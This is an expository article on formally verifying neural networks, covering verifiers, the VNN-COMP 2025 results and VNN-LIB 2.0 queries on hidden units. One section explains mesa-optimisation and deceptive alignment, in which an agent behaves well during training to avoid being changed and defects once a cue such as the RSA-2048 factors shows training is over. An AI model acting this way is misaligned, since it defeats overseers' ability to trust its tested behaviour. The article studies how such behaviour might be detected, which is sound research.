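# Formally verifying internal properties of neural networks

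## What is to be verified, and why behaviour is not enough

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system has a stated property. For a neural network, this means proving that the property holds for every input in a given set, including inputs that nobody has tried. Almost all such proofs concern the relation between a network's inputs and outputs. But some questions that matter for AI safety concern how a network arrives at its outputs. The best known is whether a trained model runs its own optimisation process, perhaps with an objective nobody intended. That question still has no agreed formal statement.

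### Networks, specifications and proofs

A neural network is a function that chains together many simple steps. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard case, in which each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant to each sum and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. A widely used choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The multipliers in the sums are the network's weights. A training algorithm adjusts them little by little until the network does well on a collection of examples, after which they stay fixed. An activation is the number that a unit inside the network computes for a given input, so it changes with the input.

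*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses a network small enough to check by hand, with one input, two hidden units and one output. Suppose the first hidden unit computes ReLU(x), the second computes ReLU(−x), and the output is the first minus the second. For an input of 3, the activations are 3 and 0, so the output is 3. For −3, they are 0 and 3, so the output is −3. The output always equals the input, but two trials do not establish this for infinitely many numbers. A proof needs two cases. If x is zero or more, the second unit gives 0 and the output is x. If x is negative, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives −x, so the output is 0 − (−x) = x.

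*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) distinguishes testing, which covers one input, from verification, which proves a property over a whole region of inputs. This difference matters because networks that do well on large samples can still fail on inputs very close to ones they handle correctly. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) recount in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that interest in the field grew after researchers found that imperceptible changes to an image could change how a network classified it.

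A specification is a precise statement of the property to be proved, written in a language with a fixed meaning. Usually, it states that for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) is in a set Y. For robustness, for instance, X is the set of all images within some small distance of a given photograph, and Y is the set of outputs that give the correct label the highest score. An older example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its networks take five measurements of the aircraft and an intruder and return one of five advisories. One of the engineers' specifications is that if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advisory is not "clear of conflict". Katz and colleagues proved several properties of this sort for prototype networks with 300 ReLUs each.

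A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs, typically by searching for a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output falls outside Y. If it finds one, the property is false and the engineers can study that input. If it can show that none exists, the property holds.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete. They compute a set that contains every output the network can produce but may also contain outputs it cannot, and when this set extends outside Y, they cannot reach a verdict. According to *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019), giving up completeness allows methods to handle larger models and more kinds of nonlinear function. Unsoundness is less acceptable. In the field's annual competition,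 a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

Even a sound verifier proves properties of a mathematical model of the network, which may differ slightly from the program that runs. Computers round the network's numbers to finite precision, but verifiers often treat them as exact reals. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists this mismatch among the field's well-known problems.

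### Two ways to sort a list

Selection sort and merge sort always return the same output for the same list of numbers, but they compute it differently. Selection sort scans the list for the smallest number, moves it to the front and repeats the process on the rest. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half by the same method and merges the results.

"The output is in ascending order" is an input-output property, because two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. "The program splits its list in half" is an internal property, true of merge sort and false of selection sort. We could not tell from even a complete record of inputs and outputs which of the two programs had produced it, so checking this property requires inspecting the program itself.

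The same goes for networks. If we double the weights leading into the hidden units of the small network above and halve the weights leading out, the output still equals the input everywhere, but every hidden activation is twice as large. The statement "for inputs between 0 and 1, the first hidden unit never exceeds 1" therefore holds for the original network but fails for the altered one. Both networks compute the same f, so no specification that mentions only f can distinguish them. Proving such a specification for all inputs is much stronger than testing it, but still can't show whether the hidden unit stays within its bound.

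The main reason to want a proof about a network's internals is that it might support conclusions about situations nobody had thought to specify. Proving that a network behaves well on every input requires a specification of good behaviour that covers every input, and for most tasks nobody can write one. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that in most cases there is not even a precise definition of the inputs a network will meet in use, so people commonly settle for small regions around the training examples. For a system that writes software or gives advice, it is even harder to list everything the system must never do. For an aircraft controller with five inputs, a proof of good behaviour on every input is probably enough, however the network produces that behaviour.

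### Why a learned optimiser would be a concern

The internal property that has attracted most attention comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches a set of candidates, such as possible plans, for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Training algorithms are optimisers because they search possible weights for ones that give good results. The worry is that the trained network might be an optimiser too. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, and the objective its search selects for the mesa-objective. They call the training algorithm the base optimiser, and the objective it selects for the base objective.

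"Risks from Learned Optimization" is explicit that, on this definition, being an optimiser is an internal property. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because it runs no search; the person who designed it did the searching. The paper also notes that a lookup table, which stores a separate output for each input, can never be a mesa-optimiser. If someone filled such a table with all the moves of a planning program, the two would behave identically, but only the planner would be an optimiser.

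Why would training produce a mesa-optimiser at all? Part of the answer is that search copes well with variety, and the paper has a toy model of this. Suppose the environment comes in N versions, each requiring a completely different policy. The base optimiser has a budget of P bits of optimisation, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. It can spend f(x) of the budget on building a network that does x bits of searching itself, and spread the remainder over the N versions. The optimisation that reaches each version is then

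(P − f(x))/N + x.

As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero. The second does not, because the network runs a new search in each version it meets. Diverse tasks should therefore favour mesa-optimisers, while a task like tic-tac-toe, which a few fixed rules solve perfectly, should not. The model rests on many questionable simplifications, as the paper acknowledges. It also leaves out whether a training method that moves in small steps could reach such a network, which the paper treats as a separate problem.

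The mesa-objective may differ from the base objective because training scores only the network's outputs. In one of the paper's examples, an agent learns to find the door in a maze, and all the doors during training are red. Reaching a door and reaching something red therefore earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent with the second objective would still navigate competently, but to the furniture instead of the door.

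A harder case is what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimiser does well in training because doing well keeps its own objective from being changed. In their example, training rewards an agent on a small grid for reaching corner A, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible over five episodes, of which only the first two are training. If the agent goes to B during training, the base optimiser alters it to go to A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it is not altered and can reach B in the remaining three. An agent that can predict these outcomes does best by going to A until training ends, which gives it the same training record as an agent whose objective is to reach A.

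This case shows that good test results can provide little assurance. Such a system needs some cue that training is over, and one of the cues in the paper is the factorisation of RSA-2048, a number that is extremely hard to factor. Nobody can include the factors in a test until someone finds them. A proof over all possible inputs would cover inputs containing the factors, but only if someone had specified the right behaviour for those inputs. That is easy on the grid ("go to A"), but it may not be in a complicated deployment, where a direct check for the mesa-optimiser would be very useful.

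"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) describes its analysis as speculative. It says that the systems of the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers, and that deceptive alignment requires several further conditions, including an objective that extends beyond the next update to the weights. It also says that it would be hard to tell whether a given model was a mesa-optimiser, partly because "optimiser" had no general and precise definition.

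### The 2019 passage on verification

Hubinger and colleagues discuss verification in two short paragraphs. They want to be able to check whether a learned algorithm is performing potentially dangerous optimisation, and they make three claims about how far existing tools were from making that check possible.

Verifiers still mainly check relations between inputs and outputs. Kaulen and colleagues define a problem in the 2025 competition as a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. In early 2025, Cordeiro and colleagues complained that VNN-LIB, the field's standard specification language, could not express properties of hidden units without special tooling. Version 2.0 of the language adds a way to do this, but Roy and colleagues still hold that a query should constrain the mathematical function a network represents, not the details of a particular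 model file.

A more optimistic claim is that an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once, could in principle verify arbitrary propositions about a network's activations. The claim refers to Reluplex and has a good basis, because Katz and colleagues give every hidden unit one variable for the weighted sum that enters the ReLU and another for the value that leaves it. A user can constrain these as easily as the inputs, and so can query the earlier statement that the first hidden unit never exceeds 1. But the propositions can't be arbitrary, because Reluplex handles only linear constraints, which rules out multiplying one activation by another. Checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is also NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Even with faster computers, a proposition about activations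 would still have to concern particular numbers at particular units, and "this network searches over plans" does not do so until someone has specified which numbers are the plans and which are their scores.

According to the remaining claim, the obstacle is that "we currently don't have a formal specification of optimization". When Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues posted the passage on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, a commenter called this gap a significant bottleneck and asked whether anyone was working on it. Someone replied by citing a definition that the researcher Alex Flint had recently proposed.

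The missing specification is an obstacle, but a definition alone would not be enough to prove whether a network optimises. Such a proof needs three things, and the 2019 passage focuses on only one of them.

Verifying whether a network is an optimiser requires a careful definition of "optimiser". An image classifier computes a score for every label and outputs the label with the highest score, which a loose definition would count as a search for the best candidate. Hubinger and colleagues do not regard ordinary classifiers as optimisers, so a formal definition that matched their intention would have to exclude such classifiers.

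It also needs a criterion of implementation, a rule for deciding when a network's weights and activations amount to the candidates, objectives and search that definitions of optimisation describe. This is easy to decide for the sorting programs because their source code lays out the steps. A network's weights and activations aren't labelled with steps, and if the rule for matching them to steps is lax enough, one could read almost any algorithm into almost any network.

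Finally, it needs a proof method that finishes in reasonable time on the networks people use, which have far more than the 300 ReLUs of the ACAS Xu prototypes. Verification researchers have worked most on this part, nearly always for input-output properties.

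## How verifiers prove input-output properties

A verification query consists of a network f, a condition on the inputs, and a condition describing unsafe outputs. The answer is "unsat" if no input that meets the input condition produces an unsafe output, which proves the property, and "sat" if there is such an input, which is a counterexample.

Local robustness is the most common example. Suppose a classifier computes a score y_j for each label j and gives a photograph p its correct label c. To prove that changing every pixel by up to δ leaves the label alone, we write:

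- Input condition: p_i − δ ≤ x_i ≤ p_i + δ for every pixel i.
- Unsafe condition: y_j ≥ y_c for at least one label j other than c.

The ACAS Xu property about an intruder straight ahead takes more numbers. The network's inputs are the distance ρ to the intruder in feet, the angle θ at which the intruder lies, the intruder's heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own, and the two speeds in feet per second. Angles are in radians, so a ψ close to π means that the intruder is flying back towards the aircraft. Each advisory gets a score, and the lowest score wins. Katz and colleagues wrote the property as follows:

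- Input condition: 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, own speed ≥ 980, intruder's speed ≥ 960.
- Unsafe condition: "clear of conflict" has the lowest of the five scores.

They ran this query on 42 of the system's 45 networks and proved the property for all 42 in just under eight hours total. Neither query constrains the hidden layers, though a query can do that too.

A counterexample shows that the network violates the specification, but sometimes the specification is wrong. Another ACAS Xu property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Of the 36 networks tested, 35 violated it. Katz and colleagues report that this was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. A different counterexample revealed a fault in a network, whose output differed from that of the lookup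 table it was meant to replace. The remedy was to retrain the network.

### One small network, three methods

Our example network has two inputs, x1 and x2, both between −1 and 1. Its hidden units compute h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), and its output is y = h1 + h2. We want to prove that y never exceeds 2.5, so the unsafe condition is y > 2.5.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks the smallest and largest value each quantity could take. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between −2 and 2, so h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. This bound on y is correct but too loose to be useful. y can't reach 4, because h1 reaches 2 only when x2 is 1, and h2 reaches 2 only when x2 is −1. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for both units depending on the same x2.

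Linear relaxation keeps some of that information by putting a straight line above each ReLU. Let z be the sum that enters a unit. For z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) is never more than 0.5z + 1, the line that joins the two ends of the curve. Therefore

y ≤ 0.5(x1 + x2) + 1 + 0.5(x1 − x2) + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The bound improves from 4 to 3 because the x2 terms cancel. It's still above 2.5 because the line is higher than the curve in the middle of the range, with a maximum gap of 1 at z = 0.

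The third method removes this error by splitting into cases. A ReLU is active when z is zero or more, in which case h = z, and inactive when z is negative, in which case h = 0. Once we fix the state of every unit, the whole network is linear:

- If both units are active, y = 2·x1, which is at most 2.
- If only the first is active, y = x1 + x2, which is at most 2.
- If only the second is active, y = x1 − x2, which is at most 2.
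- If neither is active, y = 0.

The true maximum is 2, so the property holds, but of the three methods only splitting proves it. The relaxation would have been enough to prove y ≤ 3.5, and on a large network it would take much less computation than splitting. If the property had been y ≤ 1.5, splitting would have found the counterexample x1 = 1 in its first case.

### Reluplex and the cost of splitting

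Two units give four cases, but the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network give 2^300, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex was designed to avoid splitting into most of these cases. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and bounds. Simplex starts from trial values, picks one that is out of bounds, moves it back within bounds, and adjusts others to keep the equations true. Reluplex similarly lets a unit's output differ temporarily from the ReLU of its input and repairs the mismatch later.

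Katz and colleagues illustrate this with the small network whose output always equals its input. Suppose we want an input between 0 and 1 that gives an output between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with every value at 0, which puts the output out of bounds, so it raises the output to 0.5. The equation for the output then forces the first hidden unit's output up to 0.5. But the sum entering that unit is still 0, so Reluplex raises the sum to 0.5, which forces the input to 0.5. After one more adjustment to the second unit, all the values are consistent, and Reluplex has found a solution without splitting the problem into cases.

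Reluplex splits on a unit only after repairing it repeatedly, five times in the experiments. It also tightens the bounds on each variable as it goes. If it can show that the sum entering a unit is always positive, that unit is active in every solution and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that once Reluplex had split on about 10% of the units, tighter bounds settled all the others. They also compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simple queries, allowing the existing solvers four hours for each. Reluplex solved all eight, in between 2 and 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three. Of the four general SMT solvers, two solved two queries each and the others solved none.

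Nobody should expect a method that avoids the splits on every network, because the problem is NP-complete. One half of the proof is simple: given a supposed counterexample, we can check it quickly by running the network. The other half shows that networks can encode hard logic puzzles. In the puzzle known as 3-SAT, each clause lists three statements of which at least one must be true, and the task is to find out whether every clause can be satisfied at once. If we write true as 1 and false as 0, a single ReLU can compute the clause "a or b or not c":

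1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c))).

A clause has the value 1 if at least one of its three statements is true and 0 if none is. A network that adds up the values of n such clauses outputs n exactly when all of them hold, so a verifier that can determine whether the output reaches n can solve the puzzle.

The query must also restrict each input to 0 or 1, since fractions could otherwise satisfy the clauses. The expression Katz and colleagues published for this step still allows values in the middle of the range, but it is easy to fix. For x between 0 and 1, x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only at 0 and 1, so the query can require it to be zero.

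NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and is a poor guide to how hard the networks people want to verify are in practice. The 2025 competition included 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable puzzles, with up to 100 variables each, encoded as networks in roughly this way. According to Kaulen and colleagues, three tools got all 100 right. A fourth, PyRAT, solved all 50 solvable puzzles but proved only 9 of the others unsolvable. This asymmetry is common because a single input is enough for a counterexample, whereas a proof has to cover the entire input set.

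### Bound propagation and branch and bound

The fastest current verifiers build on the linear relaxation. Suppose that the sum z entering a unit lies between l and u. If l is at least zero, the unit is always active, and if u is at most zero, it's always inactive, so in both cases no approximation is necessary. Otherwise,

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Bound propagation applies these inequalities throughout the network, substituting each layer into the next until it has a linear bound on the output in terms of the inputs alone. Finding the largest value of a linear expression over a box is trivial. The work consists mainly of matrix multiplication, which graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly.

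The choice of α can greatly affect how tight the bound is. In the two-unit network, α = 1 for both units gives y ≥ 2·x1, which only guarantees y ≥ −2, while α = 0 for both gives the exact bound, y ≥ 0. In deep networks the best choices aren't obvious, and poor bounds in early layers lead to worse ones later, because l and u for a late layer are computed from earlier relaxations.

Bound propagation is sound but incomplete. Branch and bound makes it complete for ReLU networks by splitting only where the bounds fail. In the two-unit example the first pass gives y ≤ 3, which isn't enough, so the verifier splits on h1:

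1. If h1 is inactive, y equals h2, which is at most 2. This branch needs no further work.
2. If h1 is active, the relaxation of h2 gives y ≤ 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, which can still reach 3. The verifier therefore splits on h2 as well, and finds y = 2·x1 or y = x1 + x2, both at most 2.

This takes three cases instead of four. The reduction is much larger in bigger networks, because closing a branch early eliminates every case below it. In a network with 300 undecided units, closing a branch after ten splits can eliminate 2^290 cases.

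A verifier can also split the inputs. If we cut the range of x2 into four equal strips and recompute the relaxation in each, the largest bound is 2.4, which proves the property without fixing the state of either unit. This suits networks with few inputs, like ACAS Xu. A photograph with thousands of pixels would require far too many pieces, so splitting on units is usually better.

α,β-CROWN, which came first in the 2025 competition, combines these ideas. According to Kaulen and colleagues, it tunes its bounds by gradient ascent, a method that improves a quantity in small steps (the α part), and uses the constraints added by each split when computing the bounds (the β part). It also adds inequalities that rule out impossible combinations of unit states, and for smaller networks it can hand the problem to an exact optimiser. NeuralSAT, which came second, starts from SMT solving instead and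 uses each contradiction it finds to avoid reaching the same one again. But it also uses relaxations to detect contradictions early, so the two traditions have largely merged.

ReLUs are easier to handle because two linear pieces describe them exactly. For smooth functions such as the sigmoid, or the softmax used in transformers, each split tightens the approximation but never makes it exact. α,β-CROWN handles these functions too, but we can no longer argue that the search must end once every unit has a fixed state.

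### Properties that relate several runs

Some input-output properties compare the network's outputs on different inputs. For example, a network is monotone in an input if raising that input, with the others fixed, never lowers the output. The two-unit network is monotone in x1 but not in x2. With x1 = 0, its output is 1 when x2 = −1 and 0 when x2 = 0. The counterexample has to be this pair of inputs, because neither one violates monotonicity by itself.

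*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) shows how to use existing verifiers to prove properties that compare a network's outputs on several inputs. The method builds a larger network with three stages. The first generates the inputs to be compared, the second runs a copy of the original network on each one, and the third computes a number that is zero or more exactly when the outputs satisfy the required relation. The first and last stages are small networks with weights set by hand. They can compute maxima as well as sums, because max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. The property holds for the original network if and only if the combined network never outputs a negative number, which is an ordinary verification query.

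Global robustness shows why the wording needs care. It sounds reasonable to demand that any two inputs within a distance δ of each other get the same label. But we can get from any input to any other in steps shorter than δ, so a network with this property would have to give every input the same label. One alternative that Boetius and Leue formalise limits how far the scores may move instead:

if |x_i − x′_i| ≤ δ for every i, then |f(x)_j − f(x′)_j| ≤ ε for every j.

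Another lets the classifier return an extra label meaning "not robust here", which exempts inputs near the boundary between two classes. The same construction also covers a simple form of fairness. It uses one copy of the network for each value of a sensitive attribute, such as sex, and requires all copies to return the same label. Boetius and Leue consider this criterion too simple because a network that never receives the attribute passes automatically, and withholding the attribute is known not to guarantee fairness.

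These properties make the verification problem larger. Two copies of a network have twice as many ReLUs as one, and a global property covers the whole input domain instead of a small region in which most units may never change state. In 2017 Katz and colleagues could prove global robustness only for small networks. Verifiers have improved since then, at least for some properties. The 2025 competition had a benchmark of networks for database and video-streaming systems, which included monotonicity queries, and α,β-CROWN solved all 194 instances.

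### Controllers and their environments

Proving that ACAS Xu gives the right advisory in a given situation doesn't prove that two aircraft will miss each other. The aircraft acts on the advisory, which changes the situation, and the network then gives a new advisory. To prove anything about collisions, we also need a model of how the aircraft move. Katz and colleagues left this step for later work.

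Let s be the state of the system, f(s) the controller's action and g(s, f(s)) the next state according to the model. The direct approach is to chain f and g together k times, which gives one large network from the starting state to the state k steps later. An unsafe condition can then include any of the states along the way. But the query grows with k, errors in the bounds accumulate from step to step, and the proof covers only the first k steps.

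Induction avoids this limit. Suppose the controller is the network whose output equals its input, and the model is g = s − 0.5·f(s), so that each step halves the distance to zero. With a single query, a verifier can prove that whenever s is between −1 and 1, the next state is too. This one-step check is enough to show that a system starting in that range stays there forever.

The hard part is finding a set of states for which this works. Researchers often train a second network, called a certificate, to define the set, then check it with a verifier. One benchmark in the 2025 competition consisted of such certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. The tools had to show that the set contained no unsafe states and that the system could never leave it. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved six of the 12 instances and found counterexamples for the other six. Another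 benchmark, for a quadrotor, used a Lyapunov function, a score for each state that has to keep falling until the system settles. α,β-CROWN, the only tool with results there, proved 68 of the 80 instances and refuted the other 12.

These networks are tiny, with 275 parameters (the weights and constants set during training) in the quadrotor benchmark and a few thousand at most in the other. Any error in the model of the environment also carries over to the proofs. In the quadrotor benchmark, that model is a small network trained to approximate the physics, so the proof applies only to the approximation. Extending it to a real quadrotor would require a bound on how far the approximation differs from the real dynamics.

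### Results from the 2025 competition

The sixth edition of VNN-COMP had 16 benchmarks in its regular track and 9 in an extended track. Seven tools completed the competition, running on rented machines of equal cost, with time limits totaling at most six hours per benchmark. The best tool on each benchmark received 100 points and the others received a proportion of that, so a perfect score in the regular track was 1,600. The table gives the regular-track results reported by Kaulen and colleagues. They scored the competition twice, once strictly and once allowing a small numerical tolerance in counterexamples.

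| Tool | Score (strict) | Properties proved (strict) | Counterexamples found (strict) | Wrong or unsupported answers (strict) | Wrong or unsupported answers (tolerant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 926 | 946 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 747 | 354 | 0 | 19 |
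| nnenum | 740.3 | 810 | 786 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,122 | 317 | 55 | 437 |

α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of roughly 2,700 instances, or about 95%. Progress on the oldest benchmark is striking. Reluplex had spent more than four days on a single ACAS Xu property and still timed out on 4 of the 45 networks, and it failed on another property altogether. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances, including these, with under two minutes allowed for each.

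The 95% is high partly because 1,080 of the instances came from a single benchmark whose networks have about 4,000 parameters. On the CIFAR-100 image classifiers, which have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, α,β-CROWN solved 64.5% of the instances. But people who propose benchmarks often remove instances that are too easy, as they did for the CIFAR-100 benchmark, so a low percentage doesn't mean that the tool fails on a typical photograph. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed seven of the 25 benchmarks, though the other participants voted on which ones to include in the regular track.

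SobolBox evaluates the network at many well-spread points, refines the most extreme results, and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. This doesn't prove the property, but more than a thousand of these verdicts were correct under strict scoring, which suggests that many of the properties weren't close to failing. On the encoded logic puzzles, it got 33 of 100 wrong, because a solution there can be a single corner of a hundred-dimensional box, which sampling can miss.

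Even tools that attempt proofs can be unsound in practice. The α,β-CROWN team contributed 50 instances with deliberately hidden counterexamples, so any reported proof is an error. NeuralSAT reported 12 of them as proved, and CORA reported 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, although its developers had the advantage of designing the test.

The next VNN-COMP results were due in Lisbon on 24 and 25 July 2026 (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*), so the 2025 figures may no longer be the best.

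### How far this is from language models

The largest network in the 2025 competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved all 18 VGGNet16 instances, 17 of them by proof. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 (2020) has 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGGNet16, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (2025) has about a trillion.

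Parameter counts understate the gap in some ways. The VGGNet16 queries concern small changes to particular images, in some cases to a single pixel. In another benchmark, the input set is what a camera sees as it moves a hundredth of a millimetre. If the input set is small enough, most units never change state, and even a big network is nearly linear over it. One benchmark has networks with up to 67 million parameters, but they have only two inputs and most of their weights are zero. A proof about everything a language model might do would have to cover a far larger input set than any of these.

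A network's architecture also affects how hard it is to verify. Language models are transformers, which multiply activations by one another and use the softmax function. The competition's benchmark for transformers contains two image classifiers, with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. Their designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. α,β-CROWN proved 62.5% of the benchmark's instances, and the next best tool proved 41.5%. Both networks had also been trained to resist small changes to their inputs, which usually makes such properties easier to prove. Developers of language models don't normally train with verification in mind.

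The benchmark closest to language models uses a language model only to turn sentences into lists of numbers. A small network with 128 hidden units then classifies the sentences from those numbers, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The verifier checks only the small network, over boxes that contain several rewordings of the same sentence. A proof covers every point in the box, but a rewording that nobody thought of may fall outside it, and the language model remains unverified. The benchmark proposal suggests that such a classifier could serve as a filter in front of a larger system.

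### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Another problem, besides scale, is the mismatch between exact numbers and the rounded ones that a running network uses. Computers store most numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. If we then subtract 16,777,216, we get 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. The order of additions can differ from one processor to another, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same input.

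This caused no visible trouble in the competition until 2025, when the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but satisfied it on another. So Kaulen and colleagues published the second set of scores, which accepts a counterexample if it comes within 0.000001 of violating the property. As a result, NNV and nnenum swapped places. NNV had come first on the CIFAR-100 benchmark under strict scoring, with 190 of 200 properties proved, but 19 of those counted as wrong under the tolerant scoring, and it came last.

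Rounding affects verifiers as well as networks. Exact arithmetic would have made Reluplex at least ten times slower, so Katz and colleagues used floating point, measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recomputed their equations if it exceeded 0.000001. The mathematical algorithm is sound, but they acknowledge that these checks increase confidence in the program without guaranteeing its soundness.

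Rounding errors are often harmless when the property holds with a margin. The two-unit network never exceeds 2 in exact arithmetic, so rounding errors of a millionth can't push it past 2.5, but a proof that y ≤ 2 would leave no room for them. For deeper networks, relying on the margin requires a bound on the total rounding error. Few tools compute one, although PyRAT's developers say that theirs accounts for floating point. A verifier could also output its proof in a form that a small, separate program can check with exact arithmetic. This would catch errors in the verifier, but not differences between the mathematical network and the one that runs. Kaulen and colleagues would like the competition to require such proofs eventually.

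## What can be proved about activations

A verifier has to bound a network's hidden units before it can bound the output, so it needs little extra machinery to prove statements about those units. The main inconvenience used to be writing such statements down. Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, announced in December 2025, makes hidden layers part of the standard language (Daggitt 2025, *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*).

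### Hidden units in VNN-LIB 2.0

A query now consists of a version number, one or more network declarations and a list of assertions. A network declaration gives each input and output a variable name, a numeric type and a shape. For a hidden variable, it must also give the intermediate value's name in the model file. The model file is normally in ONNX, a common format for storing networks.

Take the network with h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and y = h1 + h2, and suppose its file stores the two activations together under the name "hidden". This query, without its version line, is a search for an input between −1 and 1 at which h1 and h2 both exceed 1:

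```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-hidden H real [2] "hidden")
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0]  1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[1]  1.0))
(assert (> H[0] 1.0))
(assert (> H[1] 1.0))
```

Indices start from zero, so H[0] is h1 and H[1] is h2. The input determines the hidden values, so a counterexample consists of input values only. Assertions can contain "and", "or", comparisons and arithmetic, but not "for all" or "there exists". The only quantifier is the implicit "there exists an input" in front of the whole list.

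The answer here is "unsat". If h1 exceeds 1, then x1 + x2 > 1, and if h2 exceeds 1, then x1 − x2 > 1. Adding these gives 2·x1 > 2, so x1 > 1, which the input bounds forbid. Interval arithmetic would miss this because each unit can reach 2 on its own. The verifier doesn't need to split into cases, since the assertions already force both units to be active.

The grammar also lets a user multiply one activation by another, which Reluplex could not handle. Verifiers don't have to support these products or hidden variables. Roy and colleagues describe a standard way for each tool to declare which features it lacks, so developers can adopt the new version without implementing all of it. They report that the teams behind several leading verifiers have committed to the standard.

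Hidden variables fit poorly with the principle that a query should constrain the function a network represents and not the details of its file. Roy and colleagues want queries to keep working when someone reorganises or re-exports a model, so a query can use its own names for the inputs and outputs. But a hidden variable must refer to a value by its name in the file. If a re-export renames that value or merges it into another step, the query stops working even though the network computes the same function.

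The standard treats every named intermediate value as a mathematical function of the input, so an assertion about H constrains a function. But H is computed by part of one particular model, and f, the function the whole model computes, doesn't determine it. The new feature therefore makes internal properties expressible by tying the query to one model's internals.

### The same function at another scale

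Suppose we multiply the weights leading into h1 by 10 and divide the weight leading out of it by 10. As in the earlier example with doubled weights, this doesn't change the function. At x1 = 0.8 and x2 = −0.5, the original activations are 0.3 and 1.3, and the new ones are 3 and 1.3. Both networks output 1.6, but the query that was "unsat" is now "sat", with this input as the counterexample.

We could make the proposition true again by raising the threshold for h1 from 1 to 10, but only because we know the scale factor. In a trained network, nobody chose the scale of each unit, and a second training run could easily produce different scales. The order of the units is just as arbitrary. If we swap h1 and h2 along with their weights, the function stays the same, but H[0] now refers to the other unit. Each hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network has 50 units, which we could arrange in about 3 × 10^64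 orders without changing any output.

A good specification can still depend on more than f, just as whether a program splits its list in half depends on more than the function it computes. But merge sort is still merge sort after we rename its variables, and rescaling or reordering a network's units shouldn't change whether "this network runs a search" is true. These changes can alter the truth of the proposition about h1 and h2, so it describes one set of weights and not yet an algorithm. It could become part of a claim about an algorithm if someone also specified what the two activations represent, since that would determine which units to look at and on what scale.

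### Activation patterns as specifications

A ReLU is on when its activation is positive and off when it is zero, so rescaling the activation by a positive number doesn't change its state. Several groups have used these on/off states to write specifications.

In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Gopinath, Converse and colleagues define a decision pattern σ, which requires some units to be on, others to be off, and leaves the rest free. They look for patterns that guarantee some property P of the output:

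for every input x, if x produces the pattern σ, then P(f(x)) holds.

If a pattern fixes a unit and all the units that feed into it, the inputs that match the pattern form a single convex region, which is often tiny. A pattern that fixes units in only one of the later layers covers a union of many such regions, and usually far more inputs.

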